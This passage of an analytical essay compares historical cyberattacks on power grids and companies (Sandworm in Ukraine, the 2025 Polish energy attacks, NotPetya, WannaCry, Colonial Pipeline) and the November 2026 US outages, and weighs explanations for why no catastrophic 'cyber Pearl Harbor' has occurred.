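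His argument depends on protective relays, devices that monitor the current on a line and cut it off before a fault can damage the equipment. The attackers had brought a tool for disabling them. According to Dragos's summary of Slowik's reassessment, they meant to cut the power, hamper the recovery and then disable the relays. Restoring power by hand had limited the first blackout. If Slowik is right, the attackers planned to make it dangerous to the station this time, because engineers hurrying to do it would be sending current through equipment that had lost some of its protection.

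The relay tool did nothing because a programming mistake made it send its messages to the wrong addresses. The list of targets was written into the program, so the attackers could not correct the mistake during the attack. A trial on a single relay would probably have exposed it.

The code shows fairly clearly that the attackers wanted to disable the relays, but Slowik inferred their reason from which tools they used and in what order. In 2018 he had discussed the same tool as a way to slow the recovery, which is a less alarming explanation of the same evidence. No one knows whether the equipment would have broken had the tool worked, since that also required a dangerous current to flow while the relays were down. Even complete success would have damaged only one transmission station, a serious loss to Kyiv but far less than the grid shutdown across large parts of a country that Panetta warned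 of.

However, the case makes the record somewhat less reassuring. The relay tool failed because the attackers were careless, not because a defender stopped it, and they could fix the mistake before trying again.

### Ukraine in 2022: simpler attacks during a war

Dragos published its findings on Industroyer in June 2017 and warned that the malware's creators had designed it for use against other countries' grids as well. Its known successor, Industroyer2, also appeared in Ukraine. In April 2022, weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers used it alongside software for erasing computers in a failed attempt to cause a blackout at a regional energy provider, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a program on the security of industrial control systems.

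Sandworm succeeded that October. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack for Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that helped the victim respond. The group had been in the victim's network since at least June. It found an outdated version of a control program and used one of the program's own utilities to send commands to the substations, so it did not need purpose-built software like Industroyer. Proska and colleagues think the work on the control system may have taken as little as two months.

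The power went off on October 10, as Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure in Ukrainian cities, including the victim's. The attackers may have had their tools ready about three weeks earlier, which suggests they were waiting for a particular moment. Mandiant did not have enough evidence to say whether the attackers had coordinated with the missile forces.

Two days after the outage, the attackers erased computers in the office network but left the control system alone, although erasing it would have helped hide evidence of the attack. Proska and colleagues suggest that different teams may have failed to coordinate. SC Media's *Ukraine’s power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* (2023) reports that the outage lasted less than a day and that Mandiant's chief analyst, John Hultquist, thought the aim was psychological. Mandiant did not say how many customers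 lost power or how it was restored.

Sandworm's attacks became narrower between 2015 and 2022. In 2015 and 2016 it combined the blackout with other sabotage, such as ruining communication devices and disabling backup power. By 2022 it was doing little more in the control network than sending the commands to cut the power. Proska and colleagues attribute the change to the faster pace of wartime operations. A simpler attack takes less time to prepare and is harder to detect, but it also does less to stop operators from switching the power back on.

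### Poland, December 2025: thirty farms and two heating plants

On December 29, 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers simultaneously hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national response team, described the attacks a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. It compared them to arson, because the attackers made no demands and seemed to want only to destroy.

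At the farms, the attackers broke into the substations that connect the turbines and solar panels to the grid, where many devices still had their factory passwords. They ruined the controllers that let the grid operator monitor and control each site remotely, and they seem to have automated at least part of the work. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. According to its analysis, the Polish power system would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

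The attack on the large heating plant followed much longer preparation. Investigators found signs from March 2025 onward of an intruder particularly interested in the industrial control systems, though they could not fully confirm that the same group was behind the activity in spring and in December. When the attackers launched data-wiping software, the plant's security software detected and blocked it.

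In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed another victim, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers reached it from one of the wind farms, through a private cellular network that both sites used to communicate with the grid operator. They began exploring that network on December 18. On the morning of December 29 they stopped several of the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system.

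Staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30 that morning, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The staff did not realize that an attack had caused the outage. Maintenance was under way, so they blamed a contractor's engineers and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other incidents that day.

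Because of mistakes like that one, small cyberattacks may be more common than the record suggests. A quieter attack on an ordinary day might have been recorded as an engineer's error, and other unexplained failures may hide similar cases. But an attack that plant staff can mistake for a botched repair is far from the event Panetta described, and undetected cases of this kind don't make it any more likely that a national blackout went unnoticed.

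Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped with those of a group known as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra, which had no publicly known history of destructive attacks. ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*. CERT Polska saw some resemblance between the erasing software and Sandworm's earlier tools, but considered it too weak to identify the attackers. Another erasing program, found at the manufacturing company, didn't help identify them either, because it had no distinctive features and an AI language model had probably written most of it.

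### How preparation, reach and damage compare

The table shows how long the attackers are known to have spent inside the networks and what they achieved. It leaves out the failed attempt of April 2022.

| Attack | Time inside beforehand | Effect | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian companies, 2015 | More than 6 months | About 225,000 customers lost power | Several hours |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | At least 6 weeks, perhaps 11 months | The substation's service area lost power | Restoration began within 30 minutes |
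| Ukrainian substations, October 2022 | More than 3 months | Power cut in one city | Less than a day |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least 3 weeks at some sites | Grid operator lost contact with 30 or more farms | None |
| Large Polish heating plant, 2025 | Perhaps 9 months | Security software blocked the attack | None |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | 11 days | A turbine and the water treatment stopped | Short; no customers affected |

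Attackers in Ukraine normally prepared for months, but those at the smaller Polish plant stopped industrial equipment after less than two weeks, which weakens the case for relying on slow preparation as a safeguard. The Polish attack was fairly crude, though. The intruders stopped the controllers, which requires much less knowledge of a plant than making a turbine run until it breaks, and the staff could undo the attack's effects with backups.

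The attackers could reach many wind and solar farms at once by repeating one method, because different farms used the same models of equipment with the same factory passwords. This is an exception to the rule that every target needs its own preparation, and it could become more important as grids rely on more small, remotely managed power stations. The attackers destroyed communication and control devices at 30 farms, but turning off the electricity would have taken further steps. By CERT Polska's analysis, even losing the power from all 30 would not have destabilized the grid.

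Panetta's scenario would require an attacker to reach many companies, keep the power off for a long time and break equipment that is hard to replace, all in one operation. The 2015 attackers reached three companies but could not keep the power off past that day. The 2016 attackers apparently tried to break equipment at one station and failed. In each of the three cases where investigators have described the recovery, staff restored service by hand or from backups, even though the attackers had tried to prevent recovery.

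Sandworm plainly understood how important that recovery was. In 2015 it cut the link between control room and substation, and a year later it used software designed to erase the control computers and disable the relays. The short outages are therefore good evidence that operators can recover from the attacks that have happened, but weaker evidence that they could recover from one that breaks transformers, because restarting by hand requires working equipment.

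## How NotPetya spread, and what other large failures cost

Sandworm spent months preparing each of its blackouts in Ukraine. In June 2017, half a year after the second one, it released a program that halted work at companies on several continents within hours. Researchers named it NotPetya because it looked like Petya, an older program. The White House later described it as the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, although it ruined data on ordinary office computers and broke no turbines or transformers.

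### From tax software to container ports

The attackers started with M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. They broke into the company that made it and hid a back door in its updates. Customers installed the updates as usual, and on June 27 the attackers used the back door to put NotPetya on those customers' computers.

After that, NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine inside each company's network without anyone directing it. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, and it also collected passwords from each computer it reached and tried them on others. A company could install Microsoft's fix almost everywhere and still lose nearly all its computers if one machine without it held a password that worked on the rest.

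On each computer, NotPetya scrambled the data needed to find its files, then displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. This made it look like ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's data and sell the key. A ransomware gang normally gives each victim a code that identifies the right key. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky found that NotPetya's codes were random, so the attackers could not have restored anyone's data.

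NotPetya hit foreign companies because it did not distinguish Ukrainian computers from others. A multinational that paid taxes in Ukraine needed tax software in its local office, and that office usually shared a network with the rest of the company. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa, according to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) in Wired, the fullest account of the attack. NotPetya spread from that computer and took down Maersk's systems around the world, and trucks queued outside its container terminals. Maersk's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. They were lucky to manage it, because NotPetya had wiped every copy of the directory that controlled who could log in to what, except one in Ghana on a machine that a power cut had knocked offline.

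Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, also reported an attack on its servers that day. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020 over NotPetya and the Ukrainian blackouts.

Inside Ukraine, NotPetya came closer than any of the grid attacks to the national paralysis Panetta warned of. Greenberg lists at least four hospitals in Kyiv, six power companies, two airports, more than 22 banks and practically every federal agency among the victims. But people could still get electricity, and nobody has established that the attack killed anyone. It would count as cyberterrorism under Dorothy Denning's test, but would fall short of the cyber Pearl Harbor Panetta described.

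### How firm the ten billion dollars is

The usual figure for the damage, more than $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed it to Greenberg.

The largest losses Greenberg attributed to named victims were much smaller. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, and FedEx lost about $400 million, mainly through its European subsidiary TNT Express. Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million. Even at the top of Maersk's range, the three companies lost less than $1.6 billion combined. Three others on Greenberg's list, Saint-Gobain, Mondelez and Reckitt Benckiser, add about $700 million. More than three-quarters of the total would therefore have fallen on victims he does not name, and the White House did not publish a calculation of their losses. The total could well be right, since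 many private companies and Ukrainian agencies never reported their losses. But like the Pentagon's figure of 250,000 intrusions, it is a rough official judgment, and outsiders cannot check it.

Even the figure for one company's loss depends on what it includes. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, well above the $870 million on Greenberg's list. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded hostile or warlike acts. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument, holding that the exclusion required some kind of military action.

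When companies publish nothing, estimators typically multiply the number of businesses affected by what they usually earn in the time they were stopped. The result can be too high, because some sales are only postponed or go to a competitor, and a supplier and its customer may both count the same loss. It can also be too low. Surnow writes in *Who Pays?*, an analysis for CSIS, that the costs companies report beyond the ransom itself, including disruption, legal fees and damage to reputation, are probably underestimates.

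### Five other failures, one of them an accident

WannaCry, ransomware that spread six weeks before NotPetya, exploited the same flaw in Windows. It reached computers in about 150 countries, and the American and British governments attributed it to North Korea. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, slowed it within hours by registering a web address he had found in its code, without yet knowing that the program stopped whenever that address answered. In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and other services, and the National Audit Office estimated that they canceled more than 19,000 appointments. The health department put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, most of it for repairs and upgrades afterwards. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, estimated worldwide losses at up to $4 billion.

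The other attacks did not spread by themselves. In May 2021 criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. By the fifth day more than 1,000 gas stations had run dry, but panic buying had emptied most of them, according to Grout in *The Eagle and the Arrow*, a personal newsletter. The difficulty of attacking industrial control systems is only limited reassurance, because the criminals caused the shutdown without having to learn how the pumps worked.

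Rivero reported in Quartz (*Stop waiting for a “cyber Pearl Harbor”*) that the lead article in a US Army journal announced that cybersecurity's "Pearl Harbor Moment" had arrived with the Colonial Pipeline attack. A month before that attack, Panetta had told the news site CyberScoop that the phrase was "a club across the head" for people who would not pay attention. Rivero argues that the real damage comes from a long series of smaller hacks. That describes most ransomware well, but NotPetya did most of its damage in a day.

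In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that passes insurance claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. They got in through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. When UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, disconnected the systems, hospitals across the country could not bill for their work, some for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put its total cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion.

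Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks after an attack at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected 5,000 organizations, many of them suppliers and dealers. The carmaker reported direct cyber costs of £196 million for the quarter. Both figures may be sound, since the carmaker's covers only the response to the attack and the Centre's includes lost production.

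On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, which insures against such outages, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

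John Arquilla objected to Panetta's phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" because cyberspace has no "Battleship Row". The Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike failures show that some industries now have something close to one, because thousands of organizations can depend on a single supplier. But so far, losing such a supplier has led to unpaid bills, canceled flights and postponed operations, and customers have recovered when the supplier did.

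### The American outages of November 2026

The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) counts at least eight American systems that failed between November 12 and 17, 2026. Americans lost access to email, flights and bank accounts, much as they do at the start of a cyber-doom scenario. Officials found no attacker, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that the failures "are not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack," according to AND Magazine's *Washington Says It Wasn't An Attack*.

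The Microsoft 365 outage was the largest. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the Windows servers that connect users to their mailboxes. The defect did no harm until three ordinary things coincided on November 12: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, Teams chat traffic had moved onto the remaining ones, and North American demand was at its peak. Servers froze, their traffic moved to others, and those froze too. More than 80 percent of the servers were affected at the worst point, and mailboxes were inaccessible for almost 24 hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained*. Some NHS hospitals canceled operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals.

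The Anderson Economic Group estimated the loss at about $7 billion, or roughly $16 for each of about 430 million users. A small change in the assumed cost of an hour without email can move an estimate like this by billions.

On November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Its network had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct aircraft between airports, while nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Some radio and radar kept working, and controllers guided the flights to safe landings, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

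The FAA and its contractor, L3Harris, explain the failure differently. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that an L3Harris technician forced through the installation of a router in Arkansas without realizing that the fiber line was faulty, and that the router then flooded the network with messages over a backup line (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). L3Harris instead stressed an incompatibility between two types of router and asked the manufacturer for a software change, Newsweek reported (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Each account puts more of the blame on someone else, and Bedford's rests on a preliminary analysis. Both agree that the failure happened during an upgrade from copper wire to fiber.

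IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* reported that Chase, JPMorgan Chase's retail bank, slowed down on November 16 and was posting transactions normally by about 6:30 that evening. The bank blamed a software bug and ruled out a cyberattack. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, citing Fox Business, reported that an FBI official traced the trouble to a software release that morning. Neither explained what the release was for.

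That gap matters for the theory Adam Segal favored, that organizations broke their own systems while rushing to secure them. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reported for Axios on November 17 that most of the outages had been attributed to software patching and otherwise seemed unrelated. The next day, CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) called rapid patching a likely major factor, citing security experts and officials.

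The theory is plausible. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI tools have made software flaws much easier to find, and that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier. Companies sometimes install emergency fixes within hours and without full testing. They also install many that they may not need, since the security company VulnCheck knew of only 1,363 flaws that attackers had exploited, out of 100,000 disclosed in 2026.

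But the explanations now on record support the theory in only one case. Clayton tied an outage of the NSA's internal communications to an urgent security fix, and Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found no other outage that anyone had explicitly and publicly linked to AI. The FAA was modernizing its network. Microsoft traced its defect to an update in July, which it has not described as a security fix. The evidence for Chase is an anonymous account that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes were to blame. Stanciuc repeats this account from The Washington Sun and notes that her own outlet could not verify it.

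The week may also have looked more unusual than it was. Downdetector, a site where users report problems, received nearly 6 million reports from American users in seven days, the most in a year. But Walker reported that it had recorded only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

The figures in the table measure different things, so they are useful for comparing orders of magnitude but not for ranking neighboring entries.

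| Event | Cause | Reach | Duration | Loss | Deaths established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Self-spreading ransomware | About 150 countries | About a week in the NHS | Up to $4 billion (Cyence) | None |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Self-spreading destructive software | Ukraine and multinationals | Days to weeks | Over $10 billion (White House) | None |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Ransomware; company shut the pipeline | US East Coast | 5 days | $4.4 million ransom; no agreed wider total | None |
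| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Ransomware | US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers | Weeks to months | About $3.1 billion to its owner in 2024 | None |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Accident: faulty update | 8.5 million computers | Hours to days | $5.4 billion to large US companies (Parametrix) | None |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Cyberattack | About 5,000 UK organizations | About 5 weeks without production | £1.9 billion (Cyber Monitoring Centre) | None |
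| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Accident: hidden defect and heavy load | More than 70 countries | Almost 24 hours | About $7 billion (Anderson Economic Group) | None |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | Accident: router installation | Departures nationwide | Under 5 hours | No agreed total | None |
| Chase, November 2026 | Accident: software bug | Chase and customers of other banks | Hours | No agreed total | None |

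The last column records what investigators have been able to show, and the actual harm may be greater. A patient who dies after a computer failure delays their care might have died anyway. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) looked for extra deaths in English hospitals during WannaCry and found none. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, compared American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 elderly or disabled patients from 2016 to 2021. In 2025 a London hospital trust found that a blood test delayed by an attack on its laboratory the year before had contributed to one patient's death. Cyberattacks have therefore probably killed people, but a few at a time and without the shock that Panetta described.

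### Choosing between control and speed

Sandworm carried out both the grid attacks and NotPetya, but they worked in opposite ways. The group tailored each blackout to its victim, which let it control the target and the timing but required months of preparation.

A self-spreading attack reaches thousands of organizations for little more effort than it takes to reach one. But once the program is released, its makers cannot easily direct or recall it, and it may hit companies in their own country, as NotPetya hit Russia's Rosneft. It also depends on something its victims have in common. NotPetya could scramble office computers because its victims used Windows and handled passwords carelessly. Breakers and furnaces differ from one site to the next, so the same program could not have opened the breakers or overheated the furnaces.

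Stuxnet copied itself onto tens of thousands of computers in many countries, but was built to do damage only where it found the particular equipment Iran used for its centrifuges. So a program can spread widely and still damage only a narrow target, if its makers know that target extremely well. Attackers may not need a self-spreading program where many sites are alike, as the Polish wind and solar farms were.

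## Why the predicted attack has not happened

Researchers have offered five main explanations for why no cyber Pearl Harbor has happened. The attack may be too hard to carry out, or attackers may gain too little from it. Governments that could do it may fear retaliation or be saving it for a war. Defenders may have become good enough to stop it. And societies may recover so quickly that even a successful attack would not cause the predicted disaster.

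More than one of these explanations can be true, but it matters which is most important. If people have been protected mainly because attacks are difficult, anything that makes attacks easier weakens that protection, whereas a war could suddenly remove protection that depends on fear of retaliation. The explanations also predict different evidence. Difficulty should lead to many failed attempts, while restraint should lead to few attempts and many intruders waiting quietly in networks. Many attempted attacks on Ukraine have failed or done little, while intruders in United States networks have mostly waited.

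### The attack is hard to carry out

In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler quoted a former intelligence official who claimed he could "shut down America" with $1 million and 20 people. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) gives this as an early example of a cyber-doom scenario, a story in which a cyberattack brings down infrastructure and then society.

The real costs look much higher. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), an exchange between two political scientists, Jon Lindsay bases a rough estimate of Stuxnet's cost on a reported American budget of $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. The figure leaves out the staff, equipment and experience the American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had.

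The attackers who built Stuxnet spent years on planning and reconnaissance, even though Iran's defenses were weak, with default passwords still in use and publicly known flaws left open. They designed it to lower the uranium enrichment plant's efficiency rather than wreck it outright. In a 2013 article on Stuxnet, Lindsay infers that they were worried about getting caught. He concludes that such weapons are complex enough to build that attack is harder, and defense more feasible, than most people supposed.

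However, Stuxnet is hard to use for estimating what a cyber Pearl Harbor would cost. Its makers wanted prolonged secret sabotage, whereas an attacker who wants a visible disaster needs to stay hidden only until the attack begins. The Hertie School in Berlin, announcing a later talk by Lindsay, also describes Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns, so the cost of a single attack is hard to separate.

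Such attacks are difficult partly for physical reasons. Panetta warned of poisoned water in major cities, but James Lewis points out in his CSIS essay that poisoning a large river or lake would take more chemicals than most companies keep on hand, and that the water would quickly dilute them.

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers a more general account, based on a trade-off among three things an attacker wants:

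- Speed is how soon the operation produces an effect.
- Intensity is how badly the operation harms each target and how many targets it reaches.
- Control is how far the attacker commands the victim's system and the effects of the attack.

Maschmeyer argues that attackers who gain speed, intensity or control tend to lose some of the other two. They work through flaws in systems that other people built, and they have to stay hidden while they learn how those systems behave. Hurrying makes them more likely to miss a backup, and they cannot supervise what happens at each target if they hit thousands at once.

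Maschmeyer tests the idea on five Russian operations in Ukraine. In 2014, hackers spent about two months preparing an attack on the election commission's computers, but they overlooked its backups, and the commission restored its systems before voting began. The 2015 blackout took 19 months to prepare, counting from the first infected emails, and cut off about 0.015 percent of the country's daily electricity consumption. He counts 31 months for the 2016 blackout because it built on the earlier work. NotPetya took about six months and did by far the most economic damage, but its makers gave up control over where it spread.

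These cases fit the theory well, but they are five operations by one country against another. Jason Healey, who helped create the American military's first joint cyber command in 1998, also doubts that the trade-off shows that cyberattacks are weak. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022), he notes that bomber commanders in the Second World War faced the same trade-off. Bombers still destroyed cities, so a trade-off among speed, intensity and control does not by itself rule out great destruction.

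Healey also objects that researchers mostly study attacks on one victim at a time. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence hid a back door in a software company's updates, which reached 18,000 organizations. The intruders spied on just over a hundred of them. In *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise* (Healey, 2022), he argues that with little extra work they could have erased data at all 18,000, which might have caused a disaster on the scale of NotPetya or larger. Breaking turbines or transformers at 18,000 organizations would have been harder, because the attackers would have needed to know each site's equipment. Difficulty therefore explains the lack of physical destruction better than the lack of wide disruption.

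### The attacker gains too little

Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that an act of war has to be violent, serve as a means to an end and have a political purpose. He wrote that no cyberattack on record met all three conditions, so the known cases were better described as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Much of his argument is about what counts as war, so a group with no political aim could kill thousands of people through a cyberattack without proving him wrong.

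Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, looked more closely at motives in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He complained that people who warned of cyberwar argued "from opportunity to outcome", inferring what an attacker would do from what it could do. To show what they left out, he imagined Japan attacking Pearl Harbor with bombs that disabled ships for hours or weeks instead of sinking them. Japan would have brought on a war with the United States without weakening the US Navy for long. The bombs would have been useful only if Japan could do lasting damage while the ships were out of action.

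Gartzke thinks most cyberattacks have this limitation, because the victim can usually repair the damage quickly. A government could instead threaten an attack to win concessions, but to make the threat believable it might have to show how it could break into the other side's systems, and the other side would then fix the vulnerability. He calls such capabilities "use and lose" and contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which stayed dangerous after they became widely known. An attacker who hides to avoid retaliation also has trouble winning concessions, because the victim does not know whom to give in to.

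According to a Lawfare review of his later book, Maschmeyer finds that cyberattacks are often less effective than older methods of subversion and sometimes carry a greater risk of escalation.

NotPetya is a problem for this explanation. Russia launched the attack but gained little lasting advantage from it and even disrupted its own state oil company. Lucas Kello, Lindsay's opponent in the 2014 exchange, had argued that scholars who look for war miss the harm that states can do between war and peace. Lindsay replied that blockades and sanctions had done such harm long before computers, with limited political effect. Even if he is right, governments have kept using blockades and sanctions, which suggests that low gain does not reliably prevent attacks.

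The explanation is weaker still for people who want destruction for its own sake. Lindsay himself gives the example of box cutters, ordinary tools that became deadly when al-Qaida used them to hijack airliners. Al-Qaida wanted to kill many people and had little fear of retaliation, but it did not use a cyberattack. This suggests that easier means were available, and that neither low gain nor deterrence explains the whole record.

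Criminals want money, and Lewis thought in 2020 that they had little to gain from physical destruction. Stopping a service can be very profitable, as the ransoms paid by Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare later showed. Ransomware gangs therefore have a motive to disrupt hospitals and pipelines but no obvious motive to destroy them.

### Governments fear retaliation or are saving the attack for a war

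Lewis also argues that the governments most able to do serious damage fear retaliation. They cannot be sure of staying anonymous, so they risk being caught spying but will not risk the massive American response that a catastrophic attack would bring. In his view, Russia and China want to do damage without starting a war.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, agree that cyberattacks have so far tended to calm crises, an effect they call "pressure release". After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump canceled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed an operation against Iranian computers. Iran did not respond with violence.

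Healey and Jervis doubt that the calm so far would survive a severe crisis. Cyberattacks work best by surprise, so a government that already expects war has a reason to use them early. A small intrusion that a rival would ignore in an ordinary year might look like the start of an invasion. They call this reversal the "escalation inversion", and they warn that the absence of a major attack comes from decades of relative peace among the major powers.

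In a chapter of *Cyber Analogies*, James Wirtz, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, described how such a strike might work. A weaker country would combine a surprise cyberattack with a conventional operation and seize what it wanted before American forces were ready. The United States would then have to accept the result or start a larger war. Wirtz's scenario is closer to Panetta's than most later versions are, because Panetta's worst case also included a physical attack.

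Gartzke agrees that a cyberattack is useful only when military force follows it, but he concludes that this favors strong states and leaves the United States fairly safe, because nobody can conquer it. The attacker in Wirtz's scenario, however, only needs to delay the United States, not conquer it, so his scenario is more plausible in a war over a place like Taiwan than as an attack with no other military purpose.

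The best evidence of preparation for such a war comes from Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft named and linked to the Chinese state in 2023. In February 2024, American agencies said the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that it was positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis, because its targets and behavior did not fit ordinary espionage. China denies involvement.

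Access alone would not black out a region, but the group also appears to have been studying how equipment worked. Dragos found that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and had taken data on the utility's procedures and grid layout.

Volt Typhoon had access for years and is not known to have damaged anything. This could reflect restraint, but an intruder saving its access for a war would behave the same way. Ferren, Segal and Doshi (2026) write in *The Cyber Gap* that American efforts at deterrence have failed to change China's behavior. This is compatible with Lewis's claim if the United States has failed to deter the break-ins but has so far deterred China from using them to cause damage.

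China may also benefit from the access in peacetime. In a report published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren and colleagues write that China wants leverage as well as the ability to cause havoc in a conflict. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that American officials took this as a warning. Gartzke's objection applies here, because defenders who know of the threat can look for the intruders and remove them, though nobody outside China knows how much access is left.

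### Defenders have improved

There is some direct evidence that experience helps defenders. Maschmeyer writes that the power companies blacked out in 2015 had all noticed the intruders months earlier and done nothing. After the 2016 attack on Kyiv, the national grid operator restored power in full within 75 minutes, compared with up to six hours the year before. The comparison is imperfect because the later attack hit one substation and the earlier one about 30, but Maschmeyer reports that the operator had learned from the earlier blackout.

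In June 2022 Microsoft credited better threat intelligence and protection of individual computers with helping Ukraine withstand a high percentage of Russia's destructive cyberattacks. Microsoft sells those services, so it has an interest in saying this. But that April, Ukrainian defenders and the security company ESET had stopped the Industroyer2 malware before it could cut off any power.

The main problem with this explanation is that no cyber Pearl Harbor happened in the 1990s or 2000s either, when defenses were weaker. The warnings may have prompted some of the later improvements, but those improvements cannot explain why no attack happened before anyone made them. American networks also do not look well defended now. Ferren and colleagues blame insecure products, old equipment and inconsistent policy, and a network where an intruder can stay for five years is not strongly defended. Stronger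 defenses explain some of the failed attacks in Ukraine much better than they explain the lack of attempts against the United States.

### Societies absorb the shock

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson assumes for the sake of argument that hackers could knock out infrastructure on a large scale, and asks whether society would then collapse. He finds a precedent for this fear in the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who expected bombing to paralyze industrial countries because power, transport and communications depended so heavily on one another.

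The Second World War tested that prediction much more severely than any cyberattack has. Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation during the war, and mass panic was rare. In Hiroshima, people partly restored electricity to some areas within a day of the atomic bomb, and employees of 12 banks began making payments from a single branch.

Lawson finds the same pattern in later disasters. The blackout of August 2003 affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, but New Yorkers did not panic, and some directed traffic. On September 11, 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an evacuation they largely organized themselves. Some people looted after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but many more helped one another, and the national economy did not collapse.

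This is good evidence against predictions of panic and social collapse. It is weaker evidence against the deaths and destruction Panetta warned of, because Hiroshima, September 11 and Katrina killed many people without causing the collapse Lawson was looking for. Even the 2003 blackout was more harmful than it seemed. Lewis writes that no one died, but Lawson cites a report of up to 11 deaths, and the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

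A longer outage in worse weather can kill more people. Much of Texas lost power during a winter storm in February 2021. People behaved no worse than in the 2003 blackout, but many had no heating, and state officials counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from the cold.

Lewis cites the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study made at the end of World War II, for its finding that production recovered from attacks. But the survey also found that repeated raids on oil plants and transport eventually crippled the German economy. A cyberattacker might struggle to sustain such a campaign, because defenders learn something from each attack about how to stop the next.

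### What happened in Ukraine and Iran

Peacetime is a poor test of these explanations, since several of them predict that little will happen. In a war, the attacker has less to lose from retaliation and may have troops ready to take advantage of a temporary outage.

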